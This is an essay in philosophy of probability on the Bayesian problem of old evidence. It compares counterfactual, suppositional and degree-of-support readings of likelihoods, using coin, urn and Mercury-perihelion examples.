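Howson considers what a person would believe if she knew less. Another approach is to suppose that the theory is true and work out how likely the evidence would then be, regardless of what anyone knows. Bayesians who read p(E|T) this way usually trace the idea to the British philosopher Frank Ramsey.

In a footnote to *General Propositions and Causality*, written in 1929, Ramsey considers two people arguing about whether q will happen if p does, when neither is sure of p. He describes them as "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis. In doing so, they fix their degrees of belief in q given p. Some later papers, including Sprenger's, date this passage to 1926, the year of Ramsey's essay *Truth and Probability*. Sisti, in *Ramsey's Lost Counterfactual*, correctly places it in the 1929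 essay. *Truth and Probability* defines the degree of belief in q given p by the ratio formula, while the footnote describes how someone might arrive at that degree of belief.

Taken literally, the footnote does not help with old evidence. The woman who saw the coin land heads twice has that result in her stock of knowledge. If she adds the hypothesis that the bias is 0.4, her stock of knowledge still includes the result, so her credence in it is still 1.

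But Ramsey adds in the footnote that if someone is certain that p is false, the question can only be about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses. Sisti argues that a developed account of counterfactuals lies behind this remark, and illustrates it with Ramsey's example of a man who refuses a cake because he thinks it would make him ill, though we think it would not. Afterwards everyone agrees that he did not eat it, but we and he still disagree about what would have happened if he had, because we apply different general rules. Some of these rules are laws. Others, which Ramsey called chances, have the form "if A, then B has a certain probability".

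A hypothesis about a coin's bias looks very much like one of Ramsey's chances, so he already had what he needed to define a likelihood that depends on the theory and not on what anyone has observed. In the footnote he uses chances only when p is known to be false, whereas with old evidence E is known to be true and T is usually still in doubt. He came closer to that case in a 1928 note, *The Meaning of Hypothetical Propositions*, where, as Sisti reports, he gave the same account of "if p, then q" when p is in doubt and q is known to be true. But he was explaining what such sentences mean, not how strongly a known fact supports a theory.

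The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti held a similar view and explained it through betting. According to Baratgin's *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, he held that "if T, then E" is true when T and E are both true, false when T is true and E is false, and neither when T is false, just as a conditional bet lapses if its condition fails. De Finetti also required T to be something people can verify. Otherwise nobody could settle the bet, but this requirement would exclude the hypothesis that a coin has a bias of exactly 0.4.

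In *Conditional Prevision and Probability*, a chapter of his *Theory of Probability*, de Finetti insists that every probability is relative to the information a person has at that moment. His version therefore also gives a likelihood of 1 for someone who has seen the two heads. To get 0.16, a Bayesian has to suppose the theory true while setting aside some of what the person knows.

### A scientist without the observations

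Sprenger proposed such a reading in his 2015 paper on old evidence. Bayesians often use "confirmation" and "evidence" interchangeably, but Sprenger thinks they differ in emphasis. He takes confirmation to be an increase in degree of belief, which a known fact cannot produce, and evidence to be about how well a theory and its rivals account for the data. The static problem is therefore about how expected E is on each of them. He argues that scientists who make this comparison normally treat p(E|T) and p(E|not-T) as "principled statements about the predictive import" of T and not-T, without referring to everything they have observed.

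These probabilities still have to belong to someone. Sprenger assigns them to an imagined scientist who understands the theory and what it implies for observations, but doesn't know the full observational history. This scientist is also an imperfect logician, which Sprenger needs for a theorem about learning that T entails E. Journal referees do something similar when they ask how probable a reported result would be if the theory were true, and how probable if it were false, although they have just read that the result occurred.

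Howson starts from what a particular person knows and removes one item, so the result depends on what else she knows. This is why the bystander's cheer reduced the Bayes factor to about 1.5. Sprenger's scientist is not a particular person. If we assume he knows nothing about what happened after the tosses, he has not heard the cheer, and the Bayes factor stays at 4.

It is less clear how much the scientist should know about Mercury. To calculate the advance of its perihelion from general relativity, he needs the mass of the Sun and the size and shape of Mercury's orbit, all of which come from observation. So he must have some of the observational record but not the part containing the anomaly, and someone has to decide where to divide it. Sprenger says statistical hypotheses provide the required probabilities immediately, and that in other cases the judgment may be straightforward, or at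 least a matter of consensus. He thinks the static problem needs a conceptual solution, an explanation of why so much scientific reasoning is counterfactual, and leaves this for later work.

### Why beliefs should match the model

Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, develops part of that explanation for statistical hypotheses. A statistical model consists of a set of possible outcomes and a family of hypotheses, each of which gives every outcome a probability. For N independent tosses of a coin with bias μ, the probability of k heads is

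(number of ways to choose k tosses from N) × μᵏ × (1 − μ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ.

For two heads in two tosses this reduces to μ², which is 0.16 for a bias of 0.4 and 0.64 for a bias of 0.8. (These biases are Sprenger's own example. His manuscript uses 0.9 by mistake when it works out the second figure, so it gives 0.81 and a Bayes factor of about 5.06 instead of 4.)

Write ρ_T(E) for the probability that hypothesis T gives to E within the model. Bayesian statisticians routinely assume that

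p(E|T) = ρ_T(E).

Sprenger asks what justifies this equality. The left-hand side is a person's conditional degree of belief and the right-hand side is a piece of mathematics, so it isn't obvious why they should be equal.

The answer matters because Bayesians often defend their method against the charge of subjectivity by arguing that enough evidence brings people with different priors together. Suppose an enthusiast starts with a credence of 0.9 in the 0.8 bias and a sceptic starts with 0.1. The coin then lands heads 16 times in 20. The Bayes factor is about 809, which raises the enthusiast's credence above 0.999 and the sceptic's to about 0.99. They converge only because they use the same likelihoods. If the sceptic were free to choose her own, she could see the same 20 tosses and keep her credence at 0.1.

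Sprenger thinks the ratio formula does not explain the equality. The coin model gives a probability for two heads on each bias, but none for the biases themselves, so it does not supply the p(T) and p(E and T) that the formula needs. People also seem to judge conditional probabilities without working out a ratio, and he cites psychological experiments that support this. In an earlier draft, *Conditional Degree of Belief* (2017), he adds that someone can have no opinion about whether a coin is fair and still be sure that a fair coin has a 3/8 probability of landing heads exactly twice in three tosses.

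Still, Sprenger accepts the ratio formula as a mathematical constraint on rational conditional credences. If E is old evidence and p(E|T) belongs to the woman's present credences, the constraint forces p(E|T) to be 1, however she arrived at it. The likelihood can be 0.16, as Sprenger wants, only if it belongs to some other set of credences, which he does not identify until the second half of the 2019 paper.

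One could instead appeal to the chance-credence principle, as the earlier calculation for Howson's view did. Sprenger objects that the principle concerns physical chances in the actual world. The statement that a fair die has a 1/36 chance of landing six on both of two rolls would be true even if no perfectly fair die had ever existed. It follows from what "fair" means in the model and gives no information about any real die.

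This objection may be too quick, because the best-known version of the principle, David Lewis's Principal Principle, is already conditional. It concerns a rational person's initial credence in E given that the chance of E is x, whether or not the chance really is x. If T includes the claim that this coin has a 0.4 chance of heads on each toss, Lewis's principle seems to give p(E|T) the value 0.16 on its own. Sprenger's alternative is more useful for people who doubt that ordinary coins have physical chances. They may give a credence of 0 to every claim that a coin has such a chance, but they can still suppose that the claim is true.

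### Inside the worlds where the theory holds

Sprenger takes conditional belief to be a basic notion and explains it by supposition. To suppose T is to consider only the possible worlds in which the system under study obeys T. If T says that the coin has a bias of 0.4, these are the worlds in which each toss has a 0.4 chance of heads, independently of the others. The worlds may differ in every other respect. Philosophers who analyse counterfactuals often need to find the possible world most similar to ours, which is notoriously hard, but here there is no need to choose, because the chance of two heads is 0.16 in every one of these worlds.

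The chance-credence principle can now do its work inside the supposed worlds, where the chances are physical chances by stipulation. A person who takes herself to be in such a world should have a credence of 0.16 in two heads, and this is an ordinary, unconditional credence. On the suppositional analysis, it is also what her conditional credence in two heads given T amounts to. Therefore

p(E|T) = credence in E within the T-worlds = chance of E in the T-worlds = ρ_T(E) = 0.16.

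The same steps give 0.64 for the 0.8 bias, and a Bayes factor of 4. In the 2015 preprint *Conditional Degree of Belief*, Sprenger promised to justify the match without the Principal Principle. The published version still requires a chance-credence principle, but the principle now applies to the supposed worlds instead of the actual one.

Ramsey's arguers add the supposition to what they already know, whereas Sprenger lets the supposition overrule what they know, a difference he calls crucial. Someone may know that a die is loaded, or that successive tosses of a coin influence each other, and still ask what a fair die or independent tosses would do. In such cases the likelihood is counterfactual. Sprenger still prefers the word "suppositional", because sometimes T conflicts with nothing we know. Dethier (2023), in *Supposition and (Statistical) Models*, objects that the argument conflates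 two kinds of supposition.

Old evidence makes the departure somewhat harder to defend. Two heads do not conflict with a bias of 0.4, since such a coin lands heads twice about one time in six. If T overruled only the beliefs that conflict with it, the woman would still be certain of the two heads when she supposed T true. She could not correct this with the chance-credence principle, because it applies only to people who have no information about the outcome. Sprenger admits in a note that background information might interfere with the principle but says that he has found no convincing example, though a known outcome seems to be one.

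The 2017 draft contains a better answer. Sprenger says there that the credences within the supposed worlds are initial credences, which a rational person would have before taking any evidence into account. The coin lands heads twice in some of the 0.4-bias worlds and not in others, and someone with initial credences has no information about which kind of world she is in, so her credence in two heads is 0.16. But then returning to initial credences, rather than supposing T, removes E. This also removes more than Howson's subtraction does, since it takes away everything the woman has learned about how the tosses turned out, including the cheer.

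### What the supposition provides

The main benefit is that likelihoods no longer vary from person to person. Anyone who supposes that the bias is 0.4 should arrive at 0.16, whatever her prior and past observations, so the Bayes factor is the same for everyone. Sprenger concludes that rational people cannot disagree about these conditional credences.

He restricts this claim to precise hypotheses. "The coin is biased towards heads" covers every bias above 0.5, and its likelihood is an average of the likelihoods of those biases, weighted by how probable each one is. The likelihood therefore depends on priors, which Bayesians wanted to keep out of it. If the coin lands heads twice, the likelihood is about 0.58 for someone who thinks all these biases are equally probable, but about 0.36 for someone who thinks any such bias must be close to 0.6.

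The Mercury case has the same difficulty. Some worlds that obey Newton's laws have a planet inside Mercury's orbit and others do not, so the anomaly does not have the same probability in all of them. Howson's figure of 1/100 had no clear source, and supposing Newton's theory true does not provide one. Sprenger points out that in statistical inference E has the same probability in all the relevant worlds only because the statistical hypothesis fixes it, and that conditional belief in general differs in this respect.

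Supposing a hypothesis true gives a likelihood even when the hypothesis has a probability of 0, where the ratio formula would require dividing by zero. Statisticians often let a coin's bias take any value between 0 and 1 and spread their credence evenly over that range. Every exact value, such as 0.4, then has a probability of 0, but supposing that the bias is 0.4 still gives a likelihood of 0.16. The same goes for refuted theories. If Newtonian physics strictly rules out the anomaly, a physicist who supposes that theory true gets a likelihood of 0, which most people would say it always had.

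### Models that everyone knows to be false

The method must also work for hypotheses that nobody believes. Real coin tosses are often not independent, and models in economics, psychology and climate science leave out causes that their makers know about. A scientist may therefore be certain that no hypothesis in her model is exactly true, yet still give the hypotheses positive prior probabilities, update those probabilities on data and rank the hypotheses. In *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, Olav Vassend calls this the interpretive problem.

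Sprenger presents the problem as a conflict between three claims: a positive p(T) is a person's degree of belief that T is true; T belongs to a statistical model M; and M is a strong idealisation, which the person knows or strongly suspects to be false. He gives up the first claim because scientific practice depends on the other two. Adding a catch-all hypothesis, that none of the hypotheses in M is true, would not help. An honest scientist would have to give it practically all her credence, leaving too little to distinguish between the other hypotheses.

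He therefore extends the supposition to the whole model. The prior p_M(T) is the degree of belief a person would have in T if she supposed that one of the hypotheses in M described the system fully and correctly. The likelihood becomes p_M(E|T), and the posterior becomes p_M(T|E). In the coin example with equal priors, these probabilities are the same as they were before the tosses, and the probability that the bias is 0.8 again rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

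On this view, the likelihoods belong to the same set of credences as the priors and the probability of E, because all of them come from the same supposition. They therefore obey the ratio formula, and the posteriors add up to 1, whereas mixing the woman's present credences with counterfactual likelihoods gave results that did not. She can also do the calculation after seeing the two heads, because it does not use her present credences.

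Unlike the likelihoods, the model-relative priors have no fixed values. Supposing that the coin has one of two biases does not create a chance that it has the 0.8 bias. Vassend complained that this leaves us without guidance on how to evaluate counterfactual probabilities. Sprenger accepts and welcomes this point, since a general account of Bayesian inference should leave room for different choices of prior. One option, suggested by Vassend, is to treat p_M(T) as the degree of belief that T is closer to the truth than anything else in M. Others are to choose the least informative distribution or to follow a convention that all parties regard as impartial. Vassend holds that the closest-to-the-truth reading and the counterfactual reading are equivalent. In a reply, *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, Ilkka Niiniluoto calls this claim basically correct but says the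 technical details need work.

The drawback of the extension is that the whole calculation is now about what someone would believe if M were true. A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 within the model does not make her more confident that the real coin has a bias of 0.8, and she need not bet on it. Sprenger compares her to an engineer who calculates a cannonball's path without air resistance and then has to use experience to correct the answer. He says that how to draw conclusions about the world from a model is an open question for everyone who uses models.

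In the hidden magnet example from the previous section, Howson's likelihoods both become 1 once the woman learns of the magnet, and the support disappears. Within Sprenger's model of independent tosses, the likelihoods remain 0.16 and 0.64 because they don't depend on her knowledge. She would rightly say that the model no longer applies, but she has to conclude this from what she knows about the actual coin.

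### How statisticians describe it

People who use these probabilities professionally tend to find this view unsurprising. Sprenger quotes Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics who was not a Bayesian. Fisher wrote in 1956 that significance tests rest on "hypothetical probabilities calculated from their null hypotheses" and do not lead to probability statements about the real world.

Jefferys, an astronomer, stresses that likelihoods do not depend on time, since a theory makes the same prediction before and after the observation. He also imagines that Glymour has a friend who has never heard of the anomaly, and that both start with the same prior for general relativity. When the friend learns of the anomaly, he becomes certain of the theory, because in this simplified example the only alternative rules the anomaly out. Glymour already knew about the anomaly, so his opinion does not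 change. The two now have the same information but different opinions, which Jefferys takes to refute Glymour's argument. But Glymour should never have shared his friend's prior, since he already knew a fact that eliminated the only rival. The example better supports the view that the prior, like the likelihood, must be assessed without knowledge of E.

In the blog post *The Problem of Old Evidence*, the psychologist and statistician Eric-Jan Wagenmakers finds it strange to set p(E) at 1. Suppose that in yesterday's dice game an opponent with a reputation for cheating rolled four sixes in seven throws. It is sensible to ask how probable this was with a fair die and with a loaded one. The answer is about 0.016 for a fair die and about 0.27 for a die that lands six half the time, so the throws favour the loaded die by a factor of about 17. Knowing the result does not change the calculation,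 because both probabilities are conditional on a hypothesis about the die and not on the result.

Wagenmakers compares this to testing a weather forecaster. We can give her the data up to some day last year and ask for the next day's rainfall. It doesn't matter that we know the answer, as long as she doesn't. "We are evaluating the models, not the scientists," he writes. The analogy fits Sprenger's numbers exactly but gives a different account of what they are. Sprenger insists that 0.16 is a degree of belief, held under a supposition, because Bayes's theorem has to combine it with a prior that is also a degree of belief. If the aim is only to compare how well two hypotheses predicted the throws, we need no prior, and it is hard to see why the likelihoods should have to be anyone's beliefs.

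## The view that p(E|T) measures support and not anyone's belief

Some Bayesians hold that p(E|T) measures how strongly T supports E, roughly as premises support a conclusion, rather than anyone's degree of belief. On this view, its value does not depend on who knows E or when they learned it. Rosenkrantz, in *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian* (1983), compares the likelihood to logical implication and calls it "a timeless relation between propositions".

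Rosenkrantz treats p(E) in the same way. It has to be worked out from a list of rival hypotheses T₁ to Tₙ:

p(E) = p(E|T₁) × p(T₁) + ... + p(E|Tₙ) × p(Tₙ).

For the coin with a bias of 0.4 or 0.8, the probability of two heads is 0.4 however many people have seen the tosses. Rosenkrantz reports that Glymour readily conceded, at the conference where they discussed the paper, that old evidence is no problem for this kind of Bayesian. The remaining dispute is whether any such probabilities exist.

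### Clark's urn

In *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, Climenhaga (2023) takes the probability of A given B to be a measure of how strongly B supports A, and argues that such degrees of support exist. If B entails A, the degree is 1. He otherwise claims only that these degrees do not depend on anyone's mind and that they determine how confident it is rational to be. He leaves open whether they are precise, whether we can know them without observation, and whether there is only one correct set of them.

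His main example concerns a man called Clark, who learns that an urn contains three balls, each black or white. Clark draws a white ball and puts it back. Only then does he learn that someone chose the urn by flipping a coin between two urns, U1 with one white ball and U2 with two. Let W be the white draw and K what he has just learned about the coin flip. Clark calculates:

p(U1|W and K) = (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 1/3.

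Clark's calculation is the standard textbook one. But the likelihoods he uses for a white draw from each urn, 1/3 and 2/3, can't be his present credences, because he already knows that the ball was white. His present likelihoods are both 1, and combining them with priors of 1/2 would give a posterior of 1/2 for each urn, which is wrong. The values 1/3 and 2/3 can't be his credences from before the draw either, because he had not yet thought of U1 or U2.

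Clark's case goes further than Glymour's puzzle. Van Fraassen could keep p(E|T) as a report of present belief by refusing to define confirmation in terms of it, but Clark isn't trying to measure confirmation. He wants to know how confident to be that he has U1, and for that he needs likelihoods below 1. Climenhaga points out that doctors are often in the same position. A doctor sees that a patient is tired and later learns that he never exercises. To judge whether he is anaemic, she needs the probability of tiredness in an anaemic person who does not exercise, a probability she had never considered before she knew he was tired.

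### Priors that contain no evidence

One can reply that Clark is using the credences he would have had if he had thought about the two urns earlier. Climenhaga asks how much earlier. Clark's calculation doesn't refer to a time, and the least arbitrary answer is when he first began to think, before he had any evidence. Philosophers call the credences a person would or should have with no evidence a hypothetical prior, or ur-prior, written p₀ here. Her rational credences at any later time come from conditioning p₀ on everything she has learned by then. Eells's order-free test already relied on a prior that no one needs to have held.

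Weisberg's *Varieties of Bayesianism* explains how a prior of this kind handles old evidence. We state a body of background assumptions, B, and say that E confirms T relative to B when p₀(T|E and B) is greater than p₀(T|B). We leave E out of B, so nobody has to imagine forgetting it. In the coin example, the Bayes factor for two heads is 4 if B leaves out the bystander's cheer and about 1.5 if B includes it. Both figures are correct because they measure support relative to different background assumptions.

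Someone still has to choose the assumptions B. The philosopher Patrick Maher suggests that the context of a conversation usually settles which assumptions the speakers have in mind. Weisberg also compares B to a frame of reference in relativity theory, where two events are simultaneous only relative to a frame. People used to leave the frame out because it rarely mattered, and perhaps they leave B out for the same reason.

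Climenhaga argues that p₀ is not a set of credences, using a case designed to rule out even the credences someone has at the start of life. Ernest is placed in an urn at birth and pulled out holding a white ball, which is the first thing he ever learns. He forms his first credences just afterwards. Years later, someone tells him that a coin flip decided whether he went into an urn where one of the three balls was white or an urn where two were. The correct probability for the first urn is again 1/3, but Ernest has been certain of the white ball for as long as he has had credences.

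Howson's earlier counterfactual reading survives Ernest's case. On that reading, the likelihoods are what Ernest should believe now if he knew about the coin flip but not about the ball, and this gives the right values. To refute it, Climenhaga needs evidence that no rational believer could lack. In his third case, Conrad learns that a draw from one of the two urns decided whether conscious life would ever exist, and that it would exist only if the ball was white. Conrad knows that there is conscious life, and the same calculation gives 1/3 for the urn with one white ball. No rational person could be unsure whether anything is conscious, so the likelihoods of 1/3 and 2/3 can't be the credences of any such person, however idealised.

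A defender can imagine an ideal reasoner with no evidence at all, even about herself. Climenhaga thinks this may be possible but requires awkward assumptions, such as that someone could understand what consciousness is without knowing that she is conscious. He adds that the ideal reasoner is unnecessary, because we work out how confident she would be of drawing a white ball by counting the balls in the urn, not from facts about her.

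Finding the probability by counting the balls does not show that it has nothing to do with belief. Counting could be the right way to find out what a person without the evidence ought to believe, just as we decide how confident to be of rain by looking at the sky and not at ourselves. Conrad's case is harder to explain away, but it depends on a very unusual kind of evidence.

### Conditional probability without the ratio formula

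Many who hold the support view also reject the ratio formula as a definition. The formula leaves p(E|T) undefined when p(T) is 0, even where the answer seems obvious. Weisberg gives an example from Alan Hájek. Suppose we choose a point on the Earth's surface at random. The probability that it lies exactly on the equator is 0, yet given that it is on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2.

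Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi dealt with this by starting from conditional probability. In the version Weisberg gives, a function p(B|A) is defined for every A that is not impossible, and obeys three rules:

1. For any fixed A, the values p(B|A) obey the ordinary laws of probability.
2. p(A|A) = 1.
3. p(B and C|A) = p(B|A and C) × p(C|A).

The unconditional probability p(B) is then just p(B|A) where A is a trivial truth. If we put a trivial truth for A in the third rule, with E for B and T for C, we get

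p(E and T) = p(E|T) × p(T).

When p(T) is above 0, dividing by it gives the ratio formula, which is now a theorem. So the change makes no difference to the central case of old evidence. The woman who has seen two heads has a credence of 0.2 that the bias is 0.4, and also 0.2 that the bias is 0.4 and the coin landed heads twice. The equation becomes 0.2 = p(E|T) × 0.2, so her likelihood is still 1.

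| When p(E) = 1 | Ratio formula | Primitive conditional probability |
|---|---|---|
| p(E\|T), with p(T) above 0 | 1 | 1 |
| p(T\|E) | equal to p(T) | equal to p(T) |
| p(E\|T), with p(T) = 0 but T possible | undefined | defined, and need not be 1 |
| p(T\|not-E), with not-E possible | undefined | defined |

If T is refuted because it rules out a known fact E, the third row allows p(E|T) to be 0 rather than undefined. Joyce uses the last row to extend Christensen's measure to evidence that is certain. Weisberg reports Branden Fitelson's complaint that this makes confirmation ambiguous. Joyce accepts both Christensen's measure and the usual one, and when p(E) = 1, E can support T on Christensen's measure but is irrelevant to T on the usual one.

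On either definition of conditional probability, the woman's likelihood is below 1 only if we leave the two heads out of the background. The support view is compatible with both definitions. Climenhaga notes that Timothy Williamson, who also takes probabilities to be degrees of support, keeps the ratio formula.

### Huber's case against subjective probability

Huber reached a similar conclusion by showing that the problem arises long before evidence becomes certain. A woman without her glasses thinks she sees her Scottish friend Stephen wearing a kilt. Her credence in E, the proposition that he is wearing one, is 0.6. She puts on her glasses and looks again, and her credence rises to 0.9. T is the hypothesis that all Scots wear kilts, which entails E given her knowledge that Stephen is Scottish.

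Huber gives no prior for T, so suppose that her credence in it is 0.3 after the first look. Then p(T|E) is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and by Jeffrey's rule her credence in T rises to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 after the second look. On the usual measure, p(T|E) − p(T), the kilt supports T to degree 0.2 when she can barely see it and 0.05 when she sees it well, so better evidence appears to give less support. Old evidence is the extreme case, where her credence in E reaches 1 and the support disappears.

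Huber's remedy, as with the coin seen from a distance, is to subtract her original credence in T from her present one. But the result then depends on her first opinions. Three people who now agree about everything, with a credence of 0.9 in the kilt and 0.45 in T, would get different results if they had started from different credences in the kilt.

| First credence in E | First credence in T | Support for T |
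|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.49 | −0.04 |

The subjective interpretation allows all three starting points, so the same sighting can support the hypothesis, make no difference to it or count against it. These differences don't wash out as evidence accumulates, though Bayesians usually say that differences in priors do, because the first credence remains in the formula. A Bayes factor calculated from the first credences does somewhat better, since it favours T in all three cases, but it ranges from 19 down to about 1.04.

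Huber concludes that if scientific reasoning is probabilistic at all, its probabilities can't be subjective. He thinks only an objective or logical probability function, adopted as the starting point, would determine the degree of support. He is not optimistic about finding one, and notes that this difficulty first led people to the subjective interpretation.

### Howson changes his mind

In 2017 Howson, who had defended subtraction for decades, rejected it and adopted a version of Rosenkrantz's solution. *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (Error Statistics) reports that its author was surprised enough by the change to write to Howson to check that it was real.

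He gave two reasons. The first was that known evidence may be too closely connected to the rest of a person's knowledge to be cleanly removed, as he and Urbach had already admitted. The second was that subtraction is inconsistent with the subjective theory it was meant to save. That theory requires a person's probabilities to match her actual beliefs, so if she is certain of E, she must give it a probability of 1. He now described the counterfactual strategy as an attempt to "graft Objective probability evaluations onto a subjectivist stock".

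He replaced them with an older tradition, which includes the physicists Harold Jeffreys and Edwin Jaynes and treats probability as an extension of deductive logic. Jaynes imagined a robot that works out how plausible one proposition is, given another. Suppose we give the robot Einstein's theory and C, the relevant physics of 1915 without the anomaly. The theory and C together yield a figure within the astronomers' margin of error, so the likelihood is 1. The only serious rival, classical gravitation, disagreed with the observations by far more than their probable error, so its likelihood is extremely small. The Bayes factor in favour of general relativity is therefore very large.

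Howson thinks that we need priors as well as the Bayes factor. Let E be the result of 100 tosses of a fair-looking coin, and let a silly hypothesis state that E occurred and that most of the moon is made of green cheese. The silly hypothesis makes E certain, while the hypothesis of a fair coin makes E improbable, so the Bayes factor favours the silly hypothesis. We need priors to rule it out. For general relativity, Howson appeals to its simplicity, its unity and its agreement with Newton's law in weak gravitational fields. These considerations do not give a numerical prior, but he needs only a prior that is not negligible. If the Bayes factor is 1,000, a prior of 0.1 becomes about 0.99 and a prior of 0.01 becomes about 0.91, but a prior of 0.000001 becomes only about 0.001.

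This improves on Howson's earlier illustrative figure of 1/100, because the small likelihood now comes from the known measurement errors. But if C allows for a planet like Vulcan, the likelihood is higher and depends on how probable C makes such a planet.

Howson's justification for the prior also depends more on belief than one would expect. He suggests letting the prior reflect expert opinion, and argues that physicists would not have accepted general relativity so quickly after the early tests if they had had no confidence in it beforehand. But those physicists already knew about Mercury, so their opinions are poor evidence of how plausible the theory was without that evidence.

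### What fixes the degrees

The economist John Maynard Keynes held in 1921 that probabilities are logical relations between propositions. The oldest objection to the support view is that nobody can find these relations. Ramsey replied to Keynes that he could make out no more than four simple logical relations between propositions such as "a is red" and "b is red", and that none of them was a degree of support.

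Weisberg reviews the attempts to do better. One is to say that A supports B to degree 0.7 if B is true in 70 per cent of the possible worlds where A is true, but there is no agreed way to count worlds. Rudolf Carnap tried to derive the degrees from the grammatical form of sentences in a simple language. Nelson Goodman then invented the word "grue", which applies to things that are either green and observed or blue and not observed. All observed emeralds are green, so they are also grue. If the language contains "grue" instead of "green", Carnap's method makes the observed emeralds strongly support the claim that the unobserved ones are blue. Carnap also ended up with a family of candidate measures and no compelling reason to choose one.

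Williamson responds that we don't need a definition. We use the concepts of possibility and of a set without defining them, and we understand them better as theories about them develop. Climenhaga distinguishes whether degrees of support exist from what they are like. He argues that we should accept that they exist if we can't make sense of Clark's reasoning without them, and that Ramsey's objection shows at most that they lack some of the properties Keynes attributed to them.

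Climenhaga also suggests that U1 makes a white draw probable to degree 1/3 because the contents of the urn explain the colour of the ball. On this view, applying Bayes's theorem depends on the order of explanation, not on whether Clark hears about the coin flip before or after he draws. This is a good account of urns and coins, where the hypothesis itself gives the probability. Newton's theory gives no such probability for Mercury's anomaly, so the suggestion doesn't help with the likelihoods that are hardest to determine.

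James Hawthorne (2005), in *Degree-of-belief and degree-of-support*, argues that Bayesians need degrees of belief for making decisions and degrees of support for assessing evidence. His support functions have public likelihoods but leave people largely free to choose their priors. Howson objects that a follower of Popper could then give every general theory a prior of 0, so the evidence from Mercury's orbit would never raise the probability of general relativity. Climenhaga objects that the priors have to be degrees of support too. In Conrad's calculation the prior for each urn is 1/2, but Conrad never had a credence of 1/2 in either and never should have had one.

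### From support to belief

If degrees of support are not beliefs, a rule has to connect the two. The simplest is that a person's credence in any proposition should equal the degree to which her total evidence supports it. The total evidence of the woman who watched the coin includes the two heads, so she should be certain of them and have a credence of 0.8 that the coin's bias is 0.8. She can also say that a bias of 0.4 supports two heads only to degree 0.16, without offering to bet at those odds.

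The rule treats evidence as certain, which seems wrong if she watched from a distance and is only 99 per cent sure of what she saw. Climenhaga answers that in that case her evidence is how the scene looked to her, even if she can't describe it, and that this appearance supports two heads to degree 0.99.

He also allows weaker rules, under which many support functions are correct and each person may follow a different one. This makes the view easier to accept, but it brings back part of Huber's problem, because the same kilt can support the same hypothesis strongly for one person and hardly at all for another. Only a single correct function, or a narrow range of them, would prevent this, and Climenhaga does not claim to have shown that there is one.

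Another question is what to do when we can't tell how strong the support is. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, propose that credences are beliefs about evidential probabilities. Lennertz, in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, defends a view of this kind against cases in which a person knows that her evidence points strongly one way but doesn't know which way. For example, a detective with a decisive laboratory report in a language she can't read might be about 50 per cent confident that the suspect is guilty, although she is sure that the probability on her evidence is not close to 50 per cent.

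Climenhaga notes that, according to some philosophers, people can't always tell whether they have met the requirements of rationality. On this view, there could be a correct degree to which Newton's theory supports the anomaly even if no astronomer could work it out. But an astronomer deciding how confident to be in general relativity would still have to rely on her own judgment.

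## Whether subtraction yields a definite and coherent probability

An astronomer has to know what she is estimating before she can use her own judgment to set p*(E). Glymour expected Bayesians to turn to counterfactual credences. In *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, he wrote their proposal as an unfinished sentence: use the degree of belief you would have had in E "if....". He doubted that anyone could complete it so that people really have these credences and the credences measure support. Most later objections to subtraction develop a difficulty he raised in the next few pages.

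### Looking for an earlier credence

The sentence is easy to complete for a coin. In Glymour's example, a coin lands heads twice and tails once in three tosses. Someone who uses this result to judge whether the coin is fair gives the result the probability it had before the tosses. This is easy because only the tossing separates her earlier uncertainty from her present knowledge.

Belief in Mercury's anomaly grew over half a century. Le Verrier found it in 1859, and Newcomb later arrived at a larger value. But both used only the first few terms of an infinite series without proving that the series converges, so the whole anomaly might have been a mathematical error. No one calculated it without assuming convergence until Eric Doolittle did in 1912. His result was within about two arcseconds of Newcomb's, and in the early 1920s Grossmann found that Newcomb had made an error of about that size.

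Suppose a careful astronomer's credence in the anomaly would have been 0.5 in 1860, 0.8 in 1890 and 0.99 in 1913. If a theory entails the anomaly, then p(T|E) = p(T)/p(E), so the anomaly doubles the theory's probability with the 1860 credence, raises it by a quarter with the 1890 credence and raises it by 1 per cent with the 1913 credence. Glymour added that in some cases belief in the evidence may have "waxed, waned, and waxed again". This nearly happened with Mercury after Einstein's death. Deborah Mayo, who writes Error Statistics, recalls that in the 1960s the physicist Robert Dicke claimed that the Sun is slightly flattened. This would have changed the amount left for general relativity to explain and made Einstein's figure wrong, but not enough flattening was found.

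Glymour also asked how far back in history a physicist should go. Suppose someone had measured the Sun's bending of starlight around 1900. A later physicist assessing how strongly this supported general relativity might go back to the nineteenth century, but physicists then would have found some bending quite probable, since Soldner had derived it from Newtonian principles in 1801. If support depended on such credences, we would also have to reject a great many scientific judgments, because the people who made them had not studied enough history to know what they would have believed in the earlier period.

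These points are objections to using credences from a particular date, which Howson's version of subtraction doesn't do. But the history still creates a problem for Howson, because it shows that a person's knowledge of the anomaly consists of several connected items. If they delete the sentence "Mercury's orbit has 43 unexplained arcseconds" but keep the reports of three astronomers who calculated the figure, they will be almost as sure of it as before.

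### Adding up the rival theories

When no earlier credence is available, a Bayesian can try to calculate p*(E) from the theories under discussion. If T₁ to Tₙ are the rivals of T, and C is the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the theories so far formulated is true, then

p*(E) = p*(E|T) × p*(T) + p*(E|T₁) × p*(T₁) + ... + p*(E|Tₙ) × p*(Tₙ) + p*(E|C) × p*(C).

The last term is hard to evaluate because nobody knows how probable the anomaly would be on theories that nobody has thought of. Glymour showed that leaving it out makes the probabilities incoherent. With the invented priors and likelihoods below, the full sum gives p*(E) = 0.235, and the sum without the last term gives 0.205.

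| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the anomaly | Posterior, full sum | Posterior, last term dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General relativity | 0.2 | 1 | 0.851 | 0.976 |
| Newton's theory | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Catch-all | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.128 | 0.146 |
| Total | 1 | | 1 | 1.146 |

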